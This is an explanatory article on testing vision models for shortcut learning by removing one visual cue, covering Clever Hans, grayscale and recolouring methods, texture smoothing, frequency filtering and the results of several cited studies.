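# Testing vision models for shortcuts by removing one visual cue: grayscale, texture removal and related ablations

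## What a shortcut is and how removing a cue can reveal it

A cue-ablation test measures how much a vision model depends on one property of an image, such as its colour or surface texture. The tester removes that property from the test images, changes as little else as possible, and compares the model's results before and after. Researchers do this because a model can give right answers for a reason that will not hold on other images. The classic case of this problem involves a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s.

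Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. He seemed to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes, mostly by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that explained the performances. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he got 98% of 42 trials right if the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 if nobody present had seen the card. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that nobody else knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the totals.

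The answers were evidently coming from the people. To find out how, Pfungst planned to block the horse's senses one at a time, starting with sight. Hans wore large blinders in 102 trials. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could still see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. Pfungst could not classify the other 11. Hans wore the blinders in all of these trials, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were less clear because in 39 of 108, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see anyone.

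Hans needed to see the questioner's head move. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then unknowingly jerked their heads up when the count reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, the horse tapped 20.

A *visual cue* is any property of an image that can help identify what it shows, such as colour, texture, outline, background or a caption in the corner. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it uses is no longer associated with the right answer. *Cue ablation* means removing or weakening one cue in the input while changing everything else as little as possible. In machine learning, "ablation" often means removing part of a model, but here the model stays intact and only the input changes.

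*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut learning" and brought together failures that researchers had been studying under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". One of its examples is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in the proportion of their patients who have it.

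### The models and the basic comparison

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one raw score, or *logit*, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. *Accuracy* is the share of test images for which the prediction matches the label.

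Many of the classifiers in this field were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, built to measure object recognition. A *convolutional neural network*, or CNN, slides small filters across the image and combines their responses layer by layer, so its early layers detect only patterns within small areas. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other through a mechanism called attention. A *vision-language model* links images and text. CLIP, an early example, was trained on pictures paired with captions and can classify a photograph by finding the written label that fits it best. Later models answer questions about an image in sentences.

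For any of these that gives class scores, the basic comparison is a subtraction. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as

Δ_q(x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)

where x is the original image, q is the cue, and z_c is the logit for class c, the class the model chose for the original. A positive difference means that the cue was adding support for that class.

Removing a cue can change a model's output without changing the label it predicts. Suppose a model gives a photograph a logit of 6 for "cardinal" and 3 for "blue jay". Converting the photograph to grayscale lowers the "cardinal" logit to 4, a difference of 2, and leaves the "blue jay" logit at 3. If those are the only two classes, the probability of "cardinal" falls from 95% to 73%, but the model still answers "cardinal" and its accuracy is unchanged.

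The test depends on the quality of the edited image. Wang and Lu discard any pair in which the removal failed, substantially changed something other than the cue, or left obvious editing marks. Even a clean edit can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

### Five claims about one cue

People who run these tests often move from one claim about a model to another that needs different evidence. For example, a classifier of North American birds might learn from photographs in which nearly every cardinal is a bright red male. Female cardinals are mostly buff brown, but they have the same crest and heavy bill. At least five different claims about this model and the colour red might be true.

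The model might *encode* colour, meaning that its internal activity carries information about whether the bird is red. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it is weak evidence that the model's answer depends on it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports such a gap in AlexNet, an early CNN, using test images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A probe on AlexNet's convolutional layers recovered the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture only 65.6%, even though the model tended to classify by texture.

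Recent work gives further evidence that a model can encode a cue without using it. The 2026 workshop paper *Representation Is Not Reliance* found that visual patterns used by a shortcut-trained model were still present and separable in a second model trained without the biased data. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), probes could recover an object's usual colour from a model's response to a grayscale picture. A model that recognises a cardinal by its crest may therefore still associate "red" with cardinals when the photograph contains no red.

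The model might *rely* on colour. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when a cue is removed, and it is the only item on this list that a cue-ablation test measures directly. For example, a researcher can convert the cardinal images to grayscale and measure how far the scores fall.

A model might *prefer* colour to shape, meaning that it follows colour when the two cues point to different answers. Testing for preference requires a *cue-conflict image*, such as a blue jay recoloured cardinal red. Pfungst's test in which 13 became 20 was also a conflict test, between the spoken number and the posture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that preference and reliance don't always match. A model may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, even though it is no more predictive than the other cue. It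 may also depend heavily on a cue in ordinary photographs but not follow it in a conflict.

Colour might be *sufficient*, meaning that the model could get the right answer from colour alone. A tester could replace the bird with a plain red patch and see whether the answer is still "cardinal". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses images of this sort. Its models classify small pictures of clothing with an added telltale coloured patch, background or tint, and some of the test images keep only the telltale and replace the garment with a uniform average colour. A model doesn't necessarily rely on a cue that is sufficient. If our bird model has also learned the crest and the bill, it may still recognise a gray cardinal, and the ablation will show hardly any drop even though a red patch alone would have been enough.

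Finally, colour might be a *shortcut*. For that, the model must use colour, and the link between colour and label must be accidental or unstable. Here the link is accidental because the collection left out the females. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes links created by the way people gather data from links that exist in the world. A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is an example of the first kind. Water behind waterbirds is an example of the second. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but the link is unstable because a landbird can also be photographed in front of a lake.

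According to the survey, whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the task. Water would be legitimate evidence for sorting birds by habitat, as red would be for identifying adult male cardinals. The model and its Δ would be the same whether or not the cue was a shortcut. An ablation score therefore cannot show on its own that a cue is a shortcut. That judgment also requires specifying the task and finding out how the cue became associated with the label.

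Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can overturn. They propose a fourth, under which one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model makes more errors of dependence on the first when the two disagree. They prove that where a fully correct feature exists, any model that is sometimes but not always right has a shortcut relative to it. This makes their definition too broad for a tester, who needs to distinguish a model that relies on the background from one that is just inaccurate. The first definition suits ablation best because changing the test images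 can expose such a feature.

### Why a matched test set hides a shortcut

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. This produces a *matched test set*, in which the cue correlates with the label just as it did in training. If 95% of the cardinals in the collection are red and no other bird is, a rule that calls every red bird a cardinal will find about 95% of the cardinals in the test set.

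In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing once the positions varied. It could have scored well on the original layout by using at least three different cues: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. Testing only on images with that layout could not have shown which one the network had learned to use.

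The same thing had already turned up in a real benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of nearly 10,000 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a neural network with a classifier based on an older technique, Fisher vectors. On horses their scores were almost the same, 81.60 and 80.45 in average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks true examples above false ones). About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag near the bottom edge, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the neural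 network's response. However, the network used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by the strips of plain blue that padding had added at the image borders.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) planted the cue themselves, so they knew exactly how informative it was, whereas the researchers in the previous case had to discover it. They assigned one texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and laid a texture over every image. With probability p an image got its own class's texture, and otherwise it got another's. They then trained simple classifiers on the outputs of seven fixed image representations, six of them from pretrained networks. At p = 0.10 the texture carries no information about the class, and at p = 1.00 it fully identifies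 the class, which amounts to log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

| Probability p that texture matches class | Information in the texture (bits) | Accuracy, matched test set | Accuracy, texture removed | Accuracy, texture in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.579 | 0.659 | 0.569 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.720 | 0.661 | 0.552 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.840 | 0.657 | 0.508 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 0.913 | 0.627 | 0.449 |
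| 1.00 | 3.32 | 1.000 | 0.356 | 0.114 |

Choosing a classifier by its matched score would select the one in the bottom row, which is the worst of the five at recognising the objects. Between p = 0.10 and p = 0.75, the matched score rises by 33 points while accuracy without the texture falls by three, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the overlay. The result was more extreme in a companion experiment on handwritten digits, where training with a perfectly informative texture gave a matched accuracy of 0.987 and an accuracy under conflict of 0.005.

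The column for removed texture is a cue ablation, and its top row helps address the worry that classifiers do worse simply because the images are unfamiliar. None of these classifiers had trained on images without an overlay, so if unfamiliarity were enough to ruin performance, the classifier in the top row should have done worse too. It gained eight points, presumably because the texture had only interfered with its classification.

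## Removing colour: grayscale conversion and its alternatives

Park and colleagues could remove their texture exactly because they had added it themselves. Colour in an ordinary photograph is harder to remove without changing anything else. Grayscale conversion, the usual method, can erase outlines along with the colour, and in some tests it introduces a new cue.

A colour image stores each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Grayscale conversion replaces them with a single brightness, Y. Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Time*, used the most common formula, which comes from the television standard ITU-R 601 and is built into the image library OpenCV:

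Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights add up to one, so white stays white. Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. Most vision models accept only three-channel images, so the tester then copies Y into all three channels. Each pixel becomes (Y, Y, Y), which looks gray.

Some authors round the ITU-R 601 weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Rec. 709, the later standard for high-definition television, uses roughly 0.213, 0.715 and 0.072, and some programs simply average the three channels. The choice can determine whether an object looks darker than its background, lighter than it or the same. For example, a red berry with the value (200, 0, 0) and a green leaf with the value (0, 102, 0) both round to 60 under ITU-R 601, since 0.299 × 200 = 59.8 and 0.587 × 102 = 59.9. Rec. 709 makes the berry darker than the leaf (43 against 73), while a plain average makes it lighter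 (67 against 34).

A programming mistake can have a similar effect. OpenCV stores channels in blue, green, red order, while other libraries put red first. If a tester applies the blue-first formula to a red-first image, the red and blue weights swap and the berry's grayscale value becomes 23.

### What grayscale takes away and what it leaves

When grayscale conversion removes a berry's outline as well as its colour, a model that no longer finds the berry may have depended on either. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because, as You, Barnes and Walker (2016) point out in *Perceptually Consistent Color-to-Gray Image Conversion*, people see colour in three dimensions and gray has only one. Sowmya, Govind and Soman (2017), in *Exploring the significance of using perceptually relevant image decolorization method*, show pictures in which a coloured pattern, a sun and some numbers vanish when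 converted to grayscale with the standard weights.

Both groups designed conversions that keep more of the contrast. You et al. search for the gray image that best balances staying close to the original brightness with preserving each point's contrast with its surroundings. An edge between two equally bright colours then becomes an edge between two grays. Sowmya et al. add a share of the colour information to the brightness, and choose the share for each image by scoring how much of the original structure is preserved. The best share was 0.05 for one test picture and 0.70 for another.

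Contrast-preserving conversions were not made for cue ablation, and their drawback there is that they put some of the colour information back as brightness. They are still useful as a second condition. If accuracy falls with the standard formula and recovers with a contrast-preserving one, lost edges are a likely cause of the fall, although the restored colour information could also explain the recovery.

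Standard grayscale also has the opposite fault of keeping brightness differences that went with colour. Pure yellow becomes gray level 226 and pure blue becomes 29, so a classifier could still tell many yellow birds from blue ones. Histogram equalisation weakens this cue by reassigning the gray levels so that every image uses the whole range about evenly. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* measures the effect with probes on DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained without labels. The probes had to pick an object's usual colour from ten options. They were right for 77.0% of object types with colour images, 48.6% with gray ones and 43.8% with gray ones after equalisation. Always choosing the most common colour would have scored about 14%.

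Equalisation removed only about five points, so simple brightness accounted for a small part of what remained. To check whether traces of the original pixels explained the rest, the researchers used photographs of objects in false colours, such as a blue strawberry. After conversion and equalisation, probes recovered the false colour little better than the baseline, but they could still recover the usual one. The conversion had therefore removed the colour in the pixels, but the model still associated objects with their usual colours.

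### Shuffled channels, shifted hues and new palettes

A tester can also give objects the wrong colours instead of removing colour. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) compares objects in their usual colours, in gray and in the wrong colours, while keeping shape and texture intact. This separates the effect of missing colour (usual colours versus gray) from the effect of misleading colour (gray versus wrong colours).

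Channel shuffling, the simplest way to produce wrong colours, exchanges the red, green and blue values across the whole image. If red and blue change places, the berry becomes (0, 0, 200) and the leaf stays (0, 102, 0), so the edge that grayscale erased survives. Burgert and colleagues use shuffling alongside grayscale because it breaks the usual colour relations "without altering intensity". This is true of the sum of the channels, but the brightness Y does change, from 60 to 23 for the berry. One of the six possible channel orders is the original, so a tester who picks at random should exclude it. Shuffling does not change pixels that are already gray.

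An image with randomly shuffled colours contains as much information as the original, but a given colour no longer goes with a given object. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports that networks trained on shuffled images generally did worse than networks trained on normal colour, and sometimes worse than networks trained on grayscale.

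Hue rotation represents each colour by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation and value, and changes only the hue. Rotating by 120 degrees is the same as shifting the red, green and blue channels by one place, but hue rotation gives finer control because a tester can choose any angle or recolour just one object. It can also change brightness. For example, rotating pure yellow by 180 degrees turns it pure blue and lowers Y from 226 to 29.

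*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rotated hues by 90, 180 and 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. This gave nine variants of each of 493 pictures, all with questions whose answers did not depend on colour. A model passed a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine variants. The open model InternVL2.5-78B passed 86.2% of pictures and GPT-4o passed 46.2%, or 69.9% when told to reason step by step. The pictures a model failed include any it got wrong before recolouring, so these scores do not show how often recolouring changed an answer. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) instead plots accuracy at each hue angle, with a network trained on gray images for comparison.

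Some images have no natural colour. An X-ray is a grid of measured intensities, and a lookup table called a colormap assigns a colour to each. Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, changed this table and kept the measurements. They used gray and five coloured maps, all of which get brighter as the intensity rises. They asked four vision-language models about 64 chest X-rays, three times under each map, and every prompt told the model to ignore the colours. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one coloured map changed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays.

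These models choose partly at random among likely answers, so they sometimes change an answer even when the image stays the same. To measure this, Vohra and colleagues also asked about the gray version repeatedly. Random variation alone would have changed Claude's majority answer on only about four X-rays. GPT-5.4's majority answer changed on 16 X-rays with recolouring, compared with about five expected from random variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed on 14, which was within the range expected from chance, though a more sensitive test found a small effect. Accuracy alone would have shown little of this. Claude scored 56% in gray and between 49% and 58% under the coloured maps, because some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

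The control mattered even more when the models counted cell nuclei. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL gave mostly different counts when shown the same gray image six times, and recolouring it added no detectable disagreement. Without the repeats, they would have looked like the most colour-sensitive models in the study. The colormaps differ in contrast as well as hue, so even with the repeats, the result applies to the display as a whole rather than to hue alone.

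| Method | What it destroys | What it keeps | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Hue and saturation, and edges between equally bright colours | Most edges and texture, and brightness that went with colour | As the first test of reliance on colour |
| Grayscale with equalised brightness | The above, plus each image's overall lightness and contrast | The order of the grays | When the classes differ in lightness |
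| Contrast-preserving gray | Hue and saturation | More edges, and some colour information as brightness | To check whether lost edges explain a drop |
| Channel shuffling | The usual link between colour and object | Each pixel's three values, in a new order | To test misleading colour without losing edges |
| Hue rotation | The usual link between colour and object | Saturation and value | To vary the size of the change, or recolour one object |
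| New colormap | The familiar display colours | The measured intensities and, with suitable maps, their order | For X-rays, microscopy and other single-channel images |

### How much models lose without colour

In an early test on everyday objects, removing colour lowered accuracy only slightly. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested three CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and three people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, on photographs from 16 categories, half of them in gray. The networks' accuracy fell by 4.81% on average, a statistically significant drop for all three. The people's fell by 1.88%, which was not significant, but three observers are few, and they differed in how well they coped with gray. The categories also favour shape, since they include objects that come in many colours, such as knives, bicycles,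 clocks and chairs. The result would not carry over to medical images, where Burgert and colleagues found that models depend more on colour.

Removing colour can also improve accuracy. Liang and colleagues converted the pictures for their colour questions to grayscale and recalculated the accuracy of 32 vision-language models. Accuracy fell on most tasks, as expected for questions about colour. Most models improved on optical illusions and camouflaged animals, because the colours there were misleading. Surprisingly, about half the models also did better in grayscale on pictures modelled on colour-blindness tests, where coloured dots form a number. But most of the open models had scored below 30% on the colour versions, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

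An answer that stays the same in grayscale is also hard to interpret. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used grayscale as one of several controls on three models and twelve benchmarks. With no image, the models still answered 34% to 38% of the questions correctly. A model may therefore keep its answer because the question can be answered without the image, or because the grayscale version still contains enough evidence. A text-only run helps distinguish these cases.

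Some researchers measure how much removing colour changes a model's internal representation of an image, rather than its answers. In CLIP, that representation is an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) compared paintings with their grayscale versions. The average similarity was 0.90 for AI-generated paintings and 0.89 for human ones, and Asperti concludes that colour plays a more limited role in CLIP than one might expect.

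A cosine of 0.90 is not enough to support that conclusion. It corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and the effect of a move that size depends on its direction. If an image lies 10 degrees from the boundary between the captions "cardinal" and "blue jay", a 26-degree move straight towards the boundary changes the answer, but a move parallel to it does not. Distance in this space also tracks visible change only loosely. In Asperti's own experiments, edits of less than 5% of the pixel range, almost invisible to people, moved images a long way along the directions in which the paintings varied most. The paintings were also a poor test of colour, because about 85% of their colour content was already brown or gray. Measuring reliance on colour would require using CLIP for a task and checking whether grayscale conversion changed its answers.

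Removing colour seems to make little difference to face recognition networks. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) used a network trained on colour photographs to score the similarity of pairs of faces, first in colour and then in gray. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97, with no consistent drop in gray for any of the four demographic groups tested. They then trained new networks on gray images only and tested them on colour ones. A shallow network, ResNet-18, did slightly worse than its colour-trained counterpart (96.13% against 96.38%), while a deep one, ResNet-101, did equally well (97.48% against 97.45%).

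Converting the test images to gray shows whether an existing model uses colour, while training on gray images shows whether a model could manage without it. A model may use colour heavily even if the same network trained on gray images would perform well. Here the deep networks neither used colour much nor needed it, probably because lighting and cameras vary so much that skin colour in web photographs is a poor guide to identity. Gray pictures already in the training data could also have led the networks to disregard colour, since they make up 6% to 8% of popular face collections, and 34% to 60% of the people in those collections have at least one. But when Bhatta and colleagues removed the gray pictures before training, deep networks still gained nothing from colour.

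### When gray means old

Zhou and colleagues studied a task in which being gray is evidence for a particular answer, unlike in the tests above. They showed vision-language models two photographs and asked which was taken earlier. They drew the pairs from 1,028 colour photographs from Wikimedia Commons, dated 1952 to 2025, after removing any with a visible year. Both photographs in a pair belonged to the same category: sports, politics, electronics, emergencies or a mixed group. Each of the 1,200 pairs appeared three times: with both photographs in colour, with only the older in gray, and with only the newer in gray. Guessing would score 50%.

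| Model | Both in colour (%) | Older one gray (%) | Newer one gray (%) | Gap between the gray conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.25 | 88.17 | 78.75 | 9.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.00 | 86.33 | 56.83 | 29.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.83 | 87.50 | 55.75 | 31.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.42 | 87.00 | 56.75 | 30.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.92 | 81.67 | 47.58 | 34.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.42 | 63.58 | 39.17 | 24.41 |
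| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.08 | 83.67 | 40.83 | 42.84 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 71.42 | 86.67 | 40.08 | 46.57 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.67 | 89.33 | 32.08 | 57.25 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.92 | 90.58 | 24.92 | 65.66 |
| Average | 70.89 | 84.45 | 47.28 | 37.18 |

Every model did better when the older photograph was gray and worse when the newer one was. Losing colour information should not by itself have raised accuracy in either condition, so the models were using gray as a sign of age. InternVL3.5-8B was wrong three times out of four when the newer picture was gray. Black-and-white photographs do tend to be older, but that association is useless for pictures that have been converted to grayscale with a filter.

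Converting a photograph to grayscale removes its colour but also makes it look older, and testers can detect this added cue only by converting the older and newer photographs in separate conditions. Converting only the older ones would have wrongly suggested that removing colour improves a model's ability to date photographs, while converting only the newer ones would have wrongly suggested that models depend heavily on colour for this task. The design lacks a fourth condition with both photographs in gray, which would have come closer to measuring reliance on colour itself because it removes colour without making one photograph look older than the other.

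Interpreting the gap also requires the first column. Qwen3-VL-2B had the second-smallest gap, but it was barely better than guessing when both pictures were in colour. Gemini-2.5-Pro had both the smallest gap and the best accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a new prompt could reduce this reliance on colour in five of the open models. It told the models to reason step by step and to consider whether their answer would change if the two pictures swapped colour properties. The average gap shrank from 48.51 to 27.53 points. Electronics had the smallest remaining gap, at about 8 points, probably because the age of phones and computers is easy to see. The gap for sports was still nearly 38 points.

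The models did not get better at dating photographs as the gap narrowed. With the categories combined, accuracy rose from about 39% to 49% when the newer picture was gray but fell from about 87% to 76% when the older one was. Averaged over the two conditions, the models were right slightly less often than before. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by a point even when the newer picture was gray, so its gap narrowed only because its accuracy fell further when the older one was gray.

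## Removing texture, edges or shape, and checking what was removed

Each pixel has its own colour, so a tester can remove colour without moving anything in the picture. Texture and shape are both patterns of light and dark across many pixels, so a transformation that weakens one usually weakens the other. A cat's fur and its outline, for example, both consist of places where brighter pixels meet darker ones. The tester has to pick the transformation that does the least damage to the cue being kept, then measure what it did to the images.

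*Texture* here means a surface pattern whose statistics are roughly the same throughout a region, such as fur or brickwork. *Global shape* is an object's outline and the overall arrangement of its parts, while *local shape* is the contours of its small parts, such as an ear or a paw.

### Smoothing out texture

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so nearby pixels count most, and a larger σ spreads the average over a wider area. Programs usually ignore pixels outside a k × k window. Burgert and colleagues used σ = 2 and k = 11 on images 224 pixels wide.

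Blurring an image to remove texture can also remove much of the sharp outline. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the edge of a furry animal, where the fur alternates between gray levels 90 and 110 and the background is a uniform 200. Blurring the row with σ = 2 flattens the fur to almost exactly 100, as intended, but it also raises the last fur pixel from 90 to 139 and lowers the first background pixel from 200 to 159. The step between those two pixels shrinks from 110 gray levels to 20.

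The bilateral filter avoids most of this damage. Tomasi and Manduchi (1998), in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images*, gave it its name, and Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues (2008), in *Bilateral Filtering*, write it as

BF[I]_p = (1/W_p) Σ_q G_σs(‖p − q‖) · G_σr(|I_p − I_q|) · I_q

Here I_p is the brightness of the pixel p that the filter is replacing, and q runs over its neighbours. G_σs is the Gaussian weight for the distance between p and q, as in ordinary blur, and G_σr is the Gaussian weight for their difference in brightness. W_p is the sum of the combined weights, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one.

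The two weights multiply, so a neighbour counts only if it is both close and similar in brightness. In the row above, with σs = 2 and σr = 20 gray levels, a background pixel gets a brightness weight of less than one in a million when the filter computes the last fur pixel. The fur pixels still average with one another, so their contrast falls from 20 gray levels to about 5, while the step at the outline falls only from 110 to 104. Increasing σs would not blur this edge as long as σr stays well below the height of the step.

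The filter preserves strong contrast, whether it comes from an outline or a texture. In Tomasi and Manduchi's picture of a kitten, the fine texture disappears but the whiskers stay crisp, although they are much thinner than the filter's window. By the same logic, the filter keeps a zebra's stripes and may remove the outline of a white cat on snow.

The choice of σr also matters. If σr is large compared with the range of brightness in the image, nearly every neighbour gets the same brightness weight and the filter acts like ordinary blur. Burgert and colleagues set σr to 170 and use OpenCV's names for the settings. OpenCV adds up the differences in red, green and blue, so a step of 100 gray levels in a colour image counts as 300 and gets a weight of 0.21. A tester who copies 170 into a program that measures colour differences another way will get a different filter. For example, if the program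 counts the same step as 100, the weight rises to 0.84, which brings the filter closer to ordinary blur.

Raising a bilateral filter's settings does not always remove more detail. When Tomasi and Manduchi kept σr at 100 and widened σs from 3 to 10 pixels, the image became crisper but hazy, and detail that the narrower filter had removed came back. With such a wide window, the distance between pixels hardly matters, and the filter mostly reassigns gray levels across the picture.

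Smoothing can also change colours. When Tomasi and Manduchi blurred a photograph of a red jacket against a blue sky, a broad pink-purple band appeared along the border, because the average of red and blue is a colour that neither object has. Bilateral filtering produced a much thinner band when it compared whole colours, but filtering the three colour channels separately made the band more pronounced. Bilateral filtering can also sharpen some edges and make a photograph look flat, like a cartoon, which may be unfamiliar to the model.

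A median filter replaces each pixel's brightness with the median brightness in a window around it. It removes specks and thin lines that fill less than half of the window, so it would erase the kitten's whiskers. A straight edge stays in place because most of the window around each pixel lies on that pixel's side of the edge, but sharp corners become rounder.

### Silhouettes and line drawings

Researchers can also show the object without its surface. The model-vs-human benchmark, a collection of test sets that have also been shown to people, includes silhouettes, edge-filtered photographs and sketches. It also includes stylised images, which replace the texture instead of removing it. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to compare the errors of models and people.

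A silhouette is the object's outline filled in with black. This removes texture, but also colour, shading, background and every contour inside the outline, such as a cat's eyes or a bicycle's spokes. If a model fails on a silhouette, the tester cannot tell which of these the model needed. A success is easier to interpret because it shows that the outline alone is enough.

Line drawings restore the inner contours that silhouettes lack. An edge detector can produce them automatically by marking every place where brightness changes sharply, but it also outlines strong texture, such as a zebra's stripes. A person sketching the zebra can leave the stripes out, though people also choose which contours to draw and often exaggerate them. Both kinds of drawing remove colour and shading along with the texture, so they have the same weakness as silhouettes for testing how much a model relies on texture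 in ordinary photographs.

### Filtering by frequency

Some testers define the cue by its scale, measured as spatial frequency, rather than as texture or shape. *Spatial frequency* is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Broad shading has a low frequency, and fine fur has a high one. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one.

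A *low-pass filter* keeps the low frequencies and weakens the high ones. Gaussian blur does this gradually, multiplying the contrast of a pattern by exp(−2π²σ²f²), where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. In a 224-pixel image, blur with σ = 2.5 halves the contrast of a pattern with 17 cycles across the image and leaves about 15% at 28 cycles and practically none at 56.

Shrinking an image and enlarging it again has a similar effect. Wolff and colleagues reduced images from 224 pixels to 64 and then restored the original size. This removed all detail finer than 32 cycles per image, the most that 64 pixels can hold.

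Wolff and colleagues tried this because Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier, shrinks its input to 64 pixels. Earlier work had suggested that Imagen makes human-like errors because of its generative training, but they traced most of the effect to the shrinking. A tester who blurred images for Imagen could easily remove detail that the model never receives, and wrongly conclude that it does not rely on fine texture. It therefore helps to check how a model's own software changes an image before adding a filter.

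A *high-pass filter* does the opposite, keeping thin outlines and fine texture while removing broad shading and large areas of uniform brightness. The simplest version subtracts a blurred copy from the original image and adds a medium gray so the result is visible.

Neither low-pass nor high-pass filtering cleanly separates texture from shape. A sharp edge contains a wide range of frequencies, so low-pass filtering leaves a soft outline and high-pass filtering leaves a thin one. A texture's frequency also depends on how far away the camera is. A brick wall might produce 50 cycles across the image from the other side of the street and 5 from close up. An abrupt frequency cutoff also adds ripples beside strong edges, which a gradual filter such as Gaussian blur avoids.

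### Adding noise to one frequency band

*Critical-band masking* hides a range of frequencies with noise instead of filtering it out. The method comes from hearing research, and vision scientists adapted it in the 1990s to study how people recognise letters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used it to test 14 people and 76 neural networks on photographs of objects from 16 categories.

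The researchers added random noise in one of seven frequency bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. They used four strengths of noise in each band, plus noise-free images, for a total of 29 conditions. For each band, they found the threshold, which was the strength of noise at which accuracy fell to 50%. A low threshold implied that the viewer was sensitive to that band. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds to estimate the range of frequencies to which each person or network was sensitive.

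The range for people was about one octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image. The networks' ranges were roughly two to four times as wide, so noise that people could ignore still disrupted the networks. The human figure is approximate, since it came from pooling everyone's answers, and fitting a curve to each person separately gave an average of 1.43 octaves. The noise bands were themselves an octave wide, so the experiment could hardly have detected a much narrower range. The networks' ranges were wider than either human estimate.

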